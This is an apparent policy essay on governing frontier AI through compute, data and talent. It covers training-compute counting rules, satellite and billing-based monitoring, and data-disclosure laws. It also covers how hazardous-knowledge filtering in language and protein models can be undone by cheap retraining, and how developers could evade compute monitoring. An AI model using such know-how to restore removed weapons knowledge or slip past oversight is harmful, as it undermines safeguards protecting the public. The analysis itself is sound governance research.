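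Whether abandoned work counts also depends on what the developer kept. Under the Commission's guidelines, experiments that only taught researchers how to train more efficiently do not count, and neither do failed attempts to produce synthetic data. The rejected samples from a successful attempt do count, because the developer had to generate them to find the good ones. An abandoned run that later becomes the starting point for another model would then count, because the Commission includes the compute used to train any parameters built into a model.

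The Frontier Model Forum excludes discarded versions because the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from them. The exclusion is also practical, because a company runs many experiments that help several models at once, and nobody could divide the compute for these experiments among those models without making arbitrary choices. But the exclusion makes training compute a poor guide to what a company spent on developing a model.

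Training compute is harder to count when models are merged. Suppose a developer trains ten models separately, using 10²⁵ FLOP for each, and combines them into one mixture-of-experts model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the total would appear to be 10²⁶ FLOP. Erben and colleagues would by default count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10²⁵ FLOP, because they expect such a combination to draw mostly on abilities the separate models already had. They recognised that a developer could exploit this rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. For models that share a common base and are later averaged together, they would count the base once and add the further training each model received.

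The Frontier Model Forum decides whether a system is one model or several by asking whether its parts were trained together. If a company joins several models and trains the result as a whole, the result is one model, and the company should add up all the computation. A chatbot and a separate safety filter remain two models, even if customers always use them together.

Precision is less disputed. Both the Commission and the Forum count an operation on an 8-bit number the same as one on a 32-bit number, though the 8-bit operation takes much less work from the chip. Erben and colleagues support this rule because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well at either precision. The rule also means that a developer who switches to a lower precision to save money won't reduce its official total.

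Some experimental models replace most multiplications with much simpler operations. Erben and colleagues suggested that for one such design, the 6 in the formula might fall to as little as 0.16. But they calculated this from the energy the design saves, not the number of operations it performs. If every operation counts equally, simpler ones should not reduce the total just because they use less electricity.

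### What developers know before training

The architecture method needs only two main numbers, both of which the developer chooses before training starts. The European Commission therefore expects developers to estimate total training compute before the large pre-training run, and to keep monitoring compute if the estimate is below the threshold.

How early the estimate becomes reliable is less certain. Erben and colleagues set out a rough timeline for a large model:

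| Time before training | What the developer knows | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 3–12 months | Available computing capacity, approximate parameter count | Very high |
| 1–3 months | Model design, amount of training data | Still substantial |
| 2–6 weeks | Results of smaller test runs | Moderate |
| Up to 2 weeks | Final settings and committed chips | Low |

The study describes the last stage as the best time to notify a regulator, because the developer has a reliable estimate of the compute but hasn't yet used most of it. The timeline is partly guesswork because AI companies reveal little about their planning. The study relied on limited public data, informal conversations with employees and the assumption that anyone about to spend so much money plans carefully.

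Post-training compute is harder to predict than pre-training compute. Suppose a developer plans a pre-training run of 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. If post-training later takes up 20% of the total compute, as it did for R1, the total will be about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold. The developer may decide on that extra training only after seeing how the model performs. Some companies may also move towards updating their models continuously, which would leave no final run to plan for. The Commission treats all of a developer's later work on a model as part of the same model, even after release, so the total can keep growing.

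The Commission requires developers to document their assumptions and give an estimate that, in their best judgement, is accurate to within 30%. A model with an estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore be on either side of the threshold. The Commission still asks for two significant figures, which suggests more precision than the margin allows. The Frontier Model Forum is stricter about shortcuts in the calculation, which together must change the total by less than 5%.

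Erben and colleagues found an average gap of more than 30% between the two methods. A developer whose model is near the threshold might therefore be able to choose the method that gives the more convenient answer. Such errors matter little away from the threshold, because the compute used for notable models doubles about every six months. At that rate, a 40% error amounts to less than three months of growth.

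### Estimates from outside

Outsiders find it much harder to estimate training compute when a company does not publish the relevant figures. According to one report, for example, OpenAI trained GPT-4 on about 25,000 A100 chips, each with a peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s. If an outsider knew only this and assumed the usual ranges of two to four months of training and 20% to 60% utilisation, the hardware method would give anything from about 8 × 10²⁴ to 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The highest figure is six times the lowest, and the EU's threshold lies between them.

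Better information narrows the range. Erben and colleagues cite earlier work in which the two methods usually agreed to within a factor of two, even when researchers had to guess some of the inputs. This agreement doesn't prove that the estimates are accurate, because both methods would be wrong if they relied on the same false rumour about a model.

Utilisation is particularly hard to find out. When Epoch AI analysed what had driven the growth in training compute, it had utilisation estimates for only 22 of the models it covered, and it left out changes in utilisation partly for that reason.

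Much of what the public knows about closed models' compute comes from Epoch AI's database, so its errors can spread. In *Frontier training compute*, Poleg uses the database to chart the highest estimate for any notable model up to each month, and warns that figures for recent and undisclosed models are uncertain and may change. Such a chart is especially sensitive to overestimates. If Epoch AI puts one closed model's compute too high, the line rises and stays up until a larger model appears or someone corrects the figure, whereas an estimate that is too low may not appear at all.

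## What makes large-scale compute possible to monitor?

The UK white paper called compute easier to assess and govern than data or talent, but did not explain why. A year later, Sastry and colleagues argued that large-scale compute is easier to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because only a few companies supply it. They rated compute "high" on all four properties, and no other input to training "high" on any of them.

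These are properties of hardware, whereas a training-compute threshold applies to models. A hundred thousand chips are fairly easy to find, but it is much harder to tell from outside which model, if any, they trained.

### The four properties

Large-scale compute is detectable because a big training run needs thousands of chips working together, usually in one place, where they use a lot of electricity and give off a lot of heat. Sastry and colleagues (2024) give the example of an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts (MW) before cooling. According to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), the computing hardware at the largest site, Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle in Indiana, could draw about 1,037 MW by November 2026. That is about forty times as much, and more than the city of San Diego uses on average. The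 record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

A large data centre is easy to find only if it looks different from other large buildings. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points to the cooling equipment, because a site with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 MW and needs a cooling plant that is unusual for a building of its size. The paper cites a program that recognised every data centre above 10 MW in its sample of satellite images but missed all the smaller ones. This is a single study, and the paper notes that intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

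At 40% utilisation, 10,000 H100 chips would take about a month to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP and almost ten months to reach 10²⁶. Satellite detection therefore suits the higher threshold better. It will also become less useful for any fixed threshold, because newer sites get more computation from each megawatt, so a training run of a given size will need a smaller and less visible building. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months, faster than the record for power.

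Compute is excludable because whoever controls a chip can keep others from using it. A chip that is busy with one job is also unavailable for another. Most AI development takes place on chips rented from cloud companies, which could cut off a customer that broke the rules. But this control doesn't extend to the finished model. Someone who obtains a copy needs comparatively few chips to run it, which is one reason Sastry and colleagues want governments to oversee development as well as use.

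Officials can quantify compute by counting chips and looking up their speeds. Analysts often convert different chips into "H100-equivalents" by comparing their peak speeds with that of the H100. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported the world total in January 2026. These figures measure only capacity, so a regulator would still need to find out how a developer used the chips and for which model.

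The supply chain for AI chips is concentrated at several stages. ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures almost all of those chips. Koopmanschap and Barten add that TSMC also dominates the packaging of AI chips, and that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory AI chips need. Chip design is somewhat less concentrated, because Google and Amazon also use chips they design themselves. But Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs, the most common type of AI chip, when Sastry and colleagues wrote.

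Ownership is concentrated too. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI.

Researchers disagree about how long this concentration will last. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, warns that the period in which governments can use it is getting shorter. Koopmanschap and Barten think the supply chain is unlikely to disperse in the coming years. The figures for Huawei, China's main AI chip designer, support their view for now. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. It also estimates that even with ten times its expected domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, Huawei would produce only about 11% as much as Nvidia.

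Concentration mainly helps the governments with authority over these companies. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. American officials can question domestic chip designers, cloud companies and developers. Britain has none of the companies named here, so a British regulator would depend much more on what foreign developers told it.

### Four sources of information

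A regulator can learn about training from developers' reports, cloud companies' records, chip sales and the data centres themselves. Only the developer knows all the figures needed to estimate a model's training compute, including the amount of data and any later training, so its report can give a total for a particular model. But the developer might miscount or leave out a training run. Ansari found that the EU, the UK and the United States under Executive Order 14110 all relied on developers' figures, and that none had set up an independent technical method of checking them.

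Cloud companies have useful records because they often bill customers by the chip-hour. At its peak speed for 16-bit numbers, an H100 performs about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in an hour, so reaching the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would take at least 2.8 million chip-hours. A customer that used fewer could not have reached the threshold on those chips, unless it trained with 8-bit numbers, which would halve the minimum. A customer that used more still may not have reached the threshold, because it could have spent the hours on experiments or on answering users' questions.

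Cloud companies' records are a useful check on OpenAI and Anthropic, which, as Epoch AI notes, do not own the vast majority of the compute they use. The cloud company can give a regulator a second account of how a developer used that compute. Google trains models on its own chips, so both accounts would come from Google.

Chip sales show who has the capacity for large training runs. Manufacturers know how many chips they sold, but outsiders have to infer sales from company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. Chinese owners held another 1.1 million, and the rest belonged to smaller companies or unknown owners.

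Knowing who owns a data centre isn't always enough to identify who uses it. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, for example, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user.

Anyone with satellite images can study the data centres themselves, even without the owner's cooperation. Epoch AI combines such images with building permits and company statements. It estimates a site's power from the visible cooling equipment or, more reliably, from the number and type of chips if it knows them. About 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. In September 2026 it covered 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI compute. In November, Epoch AI listed these as the four largest by power:

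| Data centre | Owner | Power for computing (MW) | Capacity (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | Amazon | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | 946 | 1,112,000 |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene | Oracle | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

New Carlisle has the most power but only the third-most computing capacity. Colossus 2 has about 50% more capacity per megawatt, so an observer who knew only a site's power could misjudge its compute considerably. Data centres also typically average 60–80% of their power capacity.

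Even someone who knew a data centre's exact capacity could infer little about the models trained there. At 40% utilisation, Colossus 2 could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in less than three days. In three months, its owner could train about thirty models with that much compute each, or one model with thirty times as much. It could also train none and use the chips to serve customers.

A regulator can learn more by comparing the sources. Suppose a developer reports 10²⁵ FLOP for its largest model, but its cloud company billed it for enough chip-hours to perform 10²⁶. The regulator could ask the developer to explain the difference. The developer may be telling the truth, since the chips may also have run failed experiments and answered users' questions, neither of which counts toward the threshold.

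### Checking the reports

Ansari assessed 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and rated how close each was to practical use. The table lists six that could help check a developer's report, plus the chip registry that Sastry and colleagues discuss.

| Method | What it could establish | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Billing records | How many chip-hours a customer used | Usable now |
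| Power monitoring | Whether a large computing site is running | Usable now for rough detection |
| Workload classification | Whether chips are training an AI model | Usable now if the operator cooperates |
| Customer identification | Who is renting the chips | Feasible soon |
| Chip registry | Who holds each chip | Proposal |
| On-chip metering | How many operations a chip performed | Research |
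| Proof of training | Whether a reported run happened as described | Research |

Cloud companies could check their large customers' identities, as the joint response to the UK compute review recommended, and also ask who owns them and what they want the chips for. Executive Order 14110 called for identity checks on foreign customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government needs such a scheme to learn how China uses compute. Ansari describes a proposal in which cloud companies would also count each customer's chip-hours, without having to look at its data or code, and issue a warning as the total approached a legal threshold. Coordination between companies would be harder, because each one sees only what a customer rents from it.

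Workload classification uses signs such as power draw and network traffic to work out what the chips are doing. In one test, classifiers identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. Researchers have not systematically tested them against operators who try to disguise their work. Methods that rely on power use alone can confuse AI training with work such as climate simulation, and no one has published their rate of false alarms.

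With on-chip metering, the chip would count its own operations. H100 chips already have counters that engineers use for debugging, but software can access them, so they offer little protection against tampering by the owner. One alternative would add a separate processor in a sealed case to monitor everything the chip does. Another would scatter about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, using less than 1% of its area.

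Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip metering would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread. If work had started in 2026, metering would have come into general use between 2031 and 2034. Each chip's count would also have to be linked to a particular model, since the same chip may work on many.

Under proof of training, chips would keep a secure log of their work, which the developer could later show to inspectors. Inspectors could rerun declared work to check the developer's account. Sastry and colleagues also discuss chips that would stop working without a valid digital licence, but call such enforcement "highly speculative".

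According to Ansari, the methods that treaties most need are the least mature. Rival governments could not rely on trusting each other's companies and would want evidence from the hardware itself. A domestic reporting law needs less, because the companies it covers have offices, auditors and employees within reach of the courts, and officials could demand existing billing records. The lack of on-chip meters is therefore a much better argument against relying on a treaty than against the kind of reporting in the UK white paper.

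### Privacy and trade secrets

Developers increasingly keep their training compute secret. The figure would help a rival estimate how much money it needed to match a model. Sastry and colleagues warn that a regulator with many such figures would be an attractive target for spies, and that employees who moved between the regulator and competing companies could take sensitive knowledge with them. Cloud companies also try to protect information about their data centres, and their customers expect them not to inspect private work.

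Sastry and colleagues suggest excluding small-scale computing and consumer hardware from monitoring. This largely answers the worry about personal privacy, since private individuals don't rent millions of chip-hours. It does little to protect trade secrets, because a high threshold would leave only the leading developers, whose figures rivals most want.

A regulator could reduce the risk by asking only for a total from the hardware method, but it would then struggle to check whether the developer had included the right computation. Cryptographic methods might eventually let a developer prove a claim without revealing the underlying details, but they too are still at the research stage.

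Governments could also misuse the information. Sastry and colleagues ask what an oppressive government might do with a registry of AI chips, and want substantive and procedural safeguards on any controls. The risk grows with the powers that accompany the information, so a government that only receives reports can do less harm than one that can remotely switch off a company's chips.

### What monitoring can miss

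Developers could spread a training run over several data centres, so that no single site looked large enough for it. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that this would make large-scale compute harder to detect. When they wrote, the largest training runs required so much communication between chips that placing the chips at separate sites was inefficient.

If that changes, satellite images and the records of any one cloud company would become less useful, but chip sales would still reveal a developer's total capacity, and a legal duty to report would still apply to the whole run. Regulators would have to add up a customer's use across companies, which would require reliable customer identification.

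Official sales figures also leave out chips that reach their users through unofficial channels. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated how many chips had entered China in violation of American export controls by the end of 2025. It combined two calculations, one based on alleged cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and the other on reports about the resale market in China. The combined estimate had a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of the trade has been discovered.

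The median is only about 3% of the world's AI compute, but about forty times the capacity of the cluster on which Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B. Defenders of monitoring can reply that the supply chain is concentrated enough for governments to track new chips from the factory onwards, but this would not locate the chips that have already disappeared. Those chips are a serious problem for an international limit on training, since a developer could break it with one hidden cluster. They matter less for a reporting law aimed at leading American developers, which mostly rent compute from well-known cloud companies.

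The growth of inference also makes monitoring harder, because a new data centre is only weak evidence that a company is training a larger model. Google estimated that inference used 60% of its machine-learning energy from 2019 to 2021, and Nvidia has put its share of machine-learning work at 80–90%. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them, which gives companies a reason to devote more chips to serving users. According to Epoch AI, the leading developers also use less than half of the world's AI compute.

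A data center operator can usually tell training from inference, because chips that serve users constantly exchange data with the internet, while training mostly uses data stored on site. Reinforcement learning makes the distinction less clear because it is a form of training that also generates huge numbers of answers. Its network traffic may still look different from inference, since those answers don't have to leave the building. But satellite images don't show network traffic, so as inference grows, regulators will depend more on the private records of cloud companies and developers.

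## Could governing data or talent do the same job?

A government can learn from compute reports which developers are training the largest models. It could try to learn the same thing by asking which companies hold the most data or employ the best researchers, but those questions are much harder to answer. The white paper's comparison therefore holds for finding frontier developers. However, rules about data can change what those developers build in some ways that no compute threshold can.

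An authority can base a legal threshold on an input only if it can detect and measure that input. To control the input, it must also be able to restrict access or attach conditions. Sastry and colleagues rated data "low" for how easily outsiders can detect it and for how concentrated its supply is, and "medium" for how easily someone can measure it or keep others from using it. They rated talent "low" for measurement and "medium" for the other three. These ratings are judgements, and several of the researchers had already urged the UK government to monitor compute, but their reasons are mostly sound.

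### Why a token count makes a poor trigger

A training dataset takes up far less physical space than the hardware that processes it. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens using 16,384 chips. Stored as plain text, at roughly four characters per token, that data would fit on a few large hard drives, which are too small to detect by satellite.

Data is also easy to copy. Once someone has published a dataset, others can download it and pass it on, even if the original host takes it down. Rival developers can use the same data at the same time, which they can't do with a chip. Companies can keep unpublished data private, and contracts, copyright and criminal law give them some protection, but Sastry and colleagues point out that these tools work badly across borders.

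Developers guard the data they do control. In a lawsuit against California, xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, claimed that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). A regulator that wanted a token count would have to rely on the developer's own figure. One of the few independent ways to check it would still require the model's training compute, which can be divided by six times the number of active parameters to get the approximate number of tokens.

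Even an honest token count would be a misleading guide to training compute. A law covering every model trained on more than 20 trillion tokens would miss Llama 3.1 405B but cover a model in the Commission's guidelines that has 600 million parameters and 36 trillion training tokens. By the architecture method, training that small model took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and training Llama took nearly 300 times as much. Officials would also have to decide whether repeated text counts each time. The Commission gives an example of a model trained on the same text 164 times, which would total 61 billion tokens if the text is counted once or 10 trillion if every repetition counts.

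Token counts also don't measure quality, so a token of spam counts the same as one from a virology textbook. Developers remove poor text to improve their models, so a model can get better as its token count falls. The material that worries a government may also be a very small part of the data, and a regulator can't tell from the total whether it is there.

### Rules about what the data contains

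Many data rules don't need a token count, because they apply to certain kinds of data whatever the size of the model. Since April 2025, for example, US Justice Department rules have restricted transfers of Americans' sensitive personal data to China and five other countries. Their numerical thresholds are based on how many people's privacy is at risk, which for genomic data is more than 100 people. A developer could expose the medical records of 200 patients with a model that took very little compute to train.

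The EU AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to publish a summary of its training content, including providers of open-source models and of models far below 10²⁵ FLOP. The form for this is in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Its main purpose is to help people exercise their legal rights, above all copyright holders and people whose personal data developers may have used. Providers must:

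- name the large public datasets they used, meaning any that made up more than 3% of the public data of that type;
- list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content (smaller companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer);
- say whether they trained on their users' data;
- name any general-purpose models on the market whose outputs they used as synthetic training data.

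A compute total in FLOP can't supply some of this information, such as whether one company trained its model on the answers of a competitor's model.

However, the summary would be nearly useless for identifying frontier models. To protect trade secrets, the European Commission asks for the amount of text in only three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, and over 10 trillion. GPT-3 and a model trained on thirty times as much data would both fall into the middle range. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 would both be in the top range, although Llama took more than ten times as much compute to train. For licensed datasets, a provider only has to say that it has them and whether they contain text, images, audio or video. The summary is also not due until the model goes on the market, so regulators can't use it to learn about a training run in advance.

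Compliance started slowly. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for every summary published by 12 January 2026 and found five, none of them from a major provider. The duty to publish a summary had applied to new models for five months by then, but the Commission's AI Office could not enforce it until August 2026, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Office will not check whether a developer used any particular work, so a rightsholder who doubts a summary has to pursue the matter separately.

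California passed a similar law, AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), developers must post a high-level summary of the datasets behind any generative AI system they have made available since January 2022. The summary must cover 12 categories of information, including whether the data contains copyrighted works or personal information, and the number of data points, which developers may give as a general range.

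xAI sued three days before the law took effect. It argued that the law violated the First, Fifth and Fourteenth Amendments, as IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his complaint that the company had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals". But as Jones Walker's *When Courts Become the Regulator* stresses, he decided only that xAI had not met the test for emergency relief, and did not rule that the law was constitutional. xAI appealed. Its trade-secret argument is strongest against publication, and would have less force against a law under which developers reported the same facts to a regulator in confidence.

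Britain has no such duty, but the idea came up in the consultation on the 2023 white paper. In response to a question about alternatives to measuring compute, the Publishers Association's *UK Government White Paper on AI Regulation* (2023) called for developers to license copyright material and be more open about their inputs. It also called for the government's central team to have the power to make AI companies report their data sources, uses and numbers of users. The amount of compute did not matter to the publishers, because a small model can infringe copyright just as a large one can.

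Three years later, the UK Government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considered four options for reform, but Simmons & Simmons' *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026) notes that ministers backed none of them. They shelved the option they had previously preferred, which would have let developers copy works for training unless the owners opted out. Commercial developers who copy protected works for training in the UK therefore still need a licence. According to the law firm Wiggin, the government plans to develop best practice on disclosure with industry first, then use it to inform any later legislation. HSF Kramer's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed* records that the House of Lords had just called for mandatory transparency.

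A British licensing rule also has limited effect on developers who train abroad. The Publishers Association complained in 2023 that AI companies were already choosing foreign locations to get around UK law. Compute reporting has the same weakness, but a government can require disclosure from developers who sell their models in its market, as the EU does.

### Taking hazardous knowledge out

A government worried about weapons might want developers to remove dangerous material from their data before training. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a review of the field, calls this "deceptively difficult". Filtering costs money, filters make mistakes, and removing text can lower the quality of the rest. Internet text also comes in many languages, and ideas of what is harmful differ between cultures.

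*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a project of EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, is the most thorough public test of filtering training data. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. For all but one, they filtered out most documents on biology that could help someone make a weapon.

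To build the filter, they used an existing language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on such biology, and flagged training documents that contained at least two of the terms. This flagged about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training. The strong filter removed every flagged document. The weak filter differed only in the last 50 billion tokens of training, where a second program reviewed the flagged documents and restored those that appeared harmless. This reduced the share of documents removed in that stage from 9.4% to 5%. The second program added less than 1% to the compute used for training.

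O'Brien and colleagues tested the models on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about knowledge that is related to biological weapons but not itself dangerous. A model can score 46% without that knowledge by always choosing the longest answer, compared with 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore dropped the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version the filtered models did no better than chance, and their scores on tests of general knowledge and reasoning did not measurably fall.

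The researchers then tried to undo the filtering, as anyone who downloads an open-weight model could. They trained the filtered models for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with the best existing protections, which developers add after the main training. One such protection, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the filtered models' missing knowledge.

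But the filtered models could still use information that someone gave them. When the researchers gave a filtered model the abstract of a relevant paper, it answered questions about the paper well. An AI system with a search tool might make up for its missing knowledge in the same way, although a person with that tool could also read the paper. Circuit breaking helped against this, so it works well alongside filtering, but none of the defenses the researchers tried withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

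There are other reasons for caution. The models were small, each trained with about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP, and their developers had not trained them to follow instructions. The tests measured recall of facts, which is only part of what someone would need to make a weapon. A much larger model might also work out some of the missing facts from general biology, but this has not been tested.

Filtering training data seems to work better against some dangers than others. Earlier researchers who removed toxic text sometimes produced models that were easier to manipulate. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a small number of documents, so a model can't learn them if those documents are missing. They suggest that a tendency to be abusive or to go along with harmful requests, by contrast, doesn't depend on precise knowledge. If this is right, a filtering rule could reduce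 what a model knows about pathogens without improving its behavior.

### Restricting the data itself

Data filtering is cheap to undo if the attacker already has suitable text. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) calculate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that retraining one of the "Deep Ignorance" models on the missing material would then cost about $50 in computing. O'Brien and colleagues expect obtaining the text to be the real obstacle. WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to create, even though the material collected was fairly harmless.

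In biology, though, the missing data may be easy to get. Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from the amino acid sequences of proteins and can help predict such things as how a mutation will affect a protein. They trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, with and without viral proteins in the training data. Leaving them out made the models worse at predicting viral proteins but left their performance on other proteins largely intact, and the effect grew with model size. In predicting the effects of mutations, most of the loss was for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, and there was almost none for the family that includes influenza.

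The researchers restored the lost performance by training the filtered models on the sequences they had left out, which came from a public database. For the largest model, this took 12 to 20 hours on a single H100 chip and cost $47 to $79. It used at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/400,000 of the EU's threshold, so no regulator watching for large training runs would notice it.

Developers of biological models already rely on filtering training data. The training data for Evo 2 leaves out viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes, and the open version of ESM3 was trained without a large set of viral proteins. Both safeguards depend on how hard it is to add the missing data back.

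Some biosecurity researchers have therefore proposed restricting the most hazardous biological datasets. Data would have hazard levels, roughly like the biosafety levels of laboratories. Most of it would stay open, but only approved researchers on secure computers could use the most hazardous data, such as results that link particular mutations to a virus's ability to spread or evade immunity. The restrictions would work best for new data, since nobody can take back what is already in public databases. They could also hinder vaccine designers, who need much of the same information, and a country that restricted its own data would gain little if others published theirs. Still, they would limit access to the dangerous knowledge directly, and they would apply to small specialised models as well as frontier ones.

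### Why expertise is hard to count

A company's employees are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of what they can do. Sastry and colleagues consider the obvious measures of scientific talent, such as citation counts, and find that they vary between fields and favour older people. These measures would work even worse in a law, because a young engineer who can keep a huge training run stable may have published nothing, and a company that stopped publishing would seem to lose talent even if it kept all its staff.

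Algorithms pose much the same problem, because in practice they are know-how that an engineer can carry to a new employer in her head. In the 1970s the US government tried and failed to restrict RSA, an encryption method. Sastry and colleagues add that such rules may mainly hamper people who obey them. However, they expect leading AI companies to become more secretive about their methods, and OpenAI's report on GPT-4 was indeed more guarded than its detailed paper on GPT-2. As companies publish less, more of the know-how will spread through people changing jobs.

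The best-known figures on where AI researchers work have the same gap, since they leave out anyone whose employer doesn't let them publish. MacroPolo, a former think tank of the Paulson Institute in Chicago, tracked researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Among roughly the top fifth, 42% worked in the United States in 2022, down from 59% in 2019, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%. Of the 2022 group, 47% had earned their first degree in China and 18% in the United States. These numbers are now four years old.

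The figures do show why governments care about AI talent. Much of America's strength in AI comes from researchers who grew up elsewhere, and most of them seem to stay. In 2025 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, looked up 100 leading Chinese researchers who had worked at American institutions in 2019 and found that 87 still did. But a government can't use such figures to tell which company is about to train a dangerous model.

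### Ways to govern people

Visa rules are the most familiar way for a government to influence where researchers work. A 2020 proclamation bars some Chinese graduate students and researchers with links to military research from entering the United States. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 fee on new H-1B visa petitions for skilled workers abroad, and the following month China introduced a visa for young scientists and engineers. It is much less certain that such rules slow a rival country, because a researcher who can't enter the United States may take a job in China.

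American export rules go further, since they also apply to conversations and documents inside the country. If an employer in the United States shares controlled technology with a foreign national, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, so the employer needs a licence if sending the technology there would require one. Permanent residents and published research are exempt. Deciding what to control is difficult. Officials can describe a machine tool by its precision, but a useful training trick may be a few lines of code unknown outside the company.

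The United States used a blunter method in October 2022. It required "US persons", which includes citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, to get a licence before helping to develop or produce advanced chips at certain factories in China. ASML quickly told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and American makers of chipmaking equipment withdrew engineers. Some executives of Chinese chip companies had to give up either their jobs or their American citizenship.

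This rule is the best evidence that a government can control know-how through people, but officials only had to check nationality and the kind of chips a factory could make, not measure anyone's expertise. The approach suited chipmaking, where a few factories depend on a few foreign suppliers. Writing training code needs no special factory, so a similar rule for AI researchers would be harder to define and enforce. The rule also governed compute, since it aimed to limit the chips China could produce.

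In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States, partly for fear that they might reveal confidential information. *The Information* reported that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. A democratic government could hardly do the same. Sastry and colleagues write that civil liberties such as privacy and the freedoms of association and thought "rightly" limit the governance of talent. The strongest reason to target compute instead may be that chips have no such rights.

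Employers restrict movement too, through non-compete clauses that stop departing staff from joining a rival for a time. California has long refused to enforce them, which helps know-how spread among the AI companies based there. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most of them nationwide, but a court blocked the ban and the agency later dropped its appeal. British courts will enforce a reasonable clause, and *Business Insider* reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind kept some British staff from joining rivals for up to a year. These clauses slow the spread of know-how for the employer's benefit, and they also make it harder to resign over a safety concern.

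Whistleblower protection makes it safer for people to share what they know. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of frontier developers who report serious dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee might reveal that a company had left a training run out of its compute report or ignored a worrying test result, neither of which would be apparent from cloud billing records. But officials can't count on such reports, because someone has to notice the problem and risk speaking up.

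Staff can also change what a company builds. Sastry and colleagues note that Google dropped Project Maven, an American defence contract, after its employees protested. In a 2019 survey, many AI researchers said they would probably join such activism if their employer asked them to do work they objected to. AI staff may therefore be more useful as a source of pressure and information than as a target for control.

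### Complements or a distraction?

All this arguably supports governing compute, data and talent together. Compute figures identify the companies training very large models, data rules affect what those models learn, and employees with whistleblower protection can tell officials when a company's reports are false. The EU already combines the first two, since every provider of a general-purpose model must provide a summary of its training data and the compute threshold identifies the few with heavier duties. The inputs can also partly substitute for one another. If a government limits a developer's chips, better methods and data become more valuable to that developer, which is a reason not to monitor chips alone.

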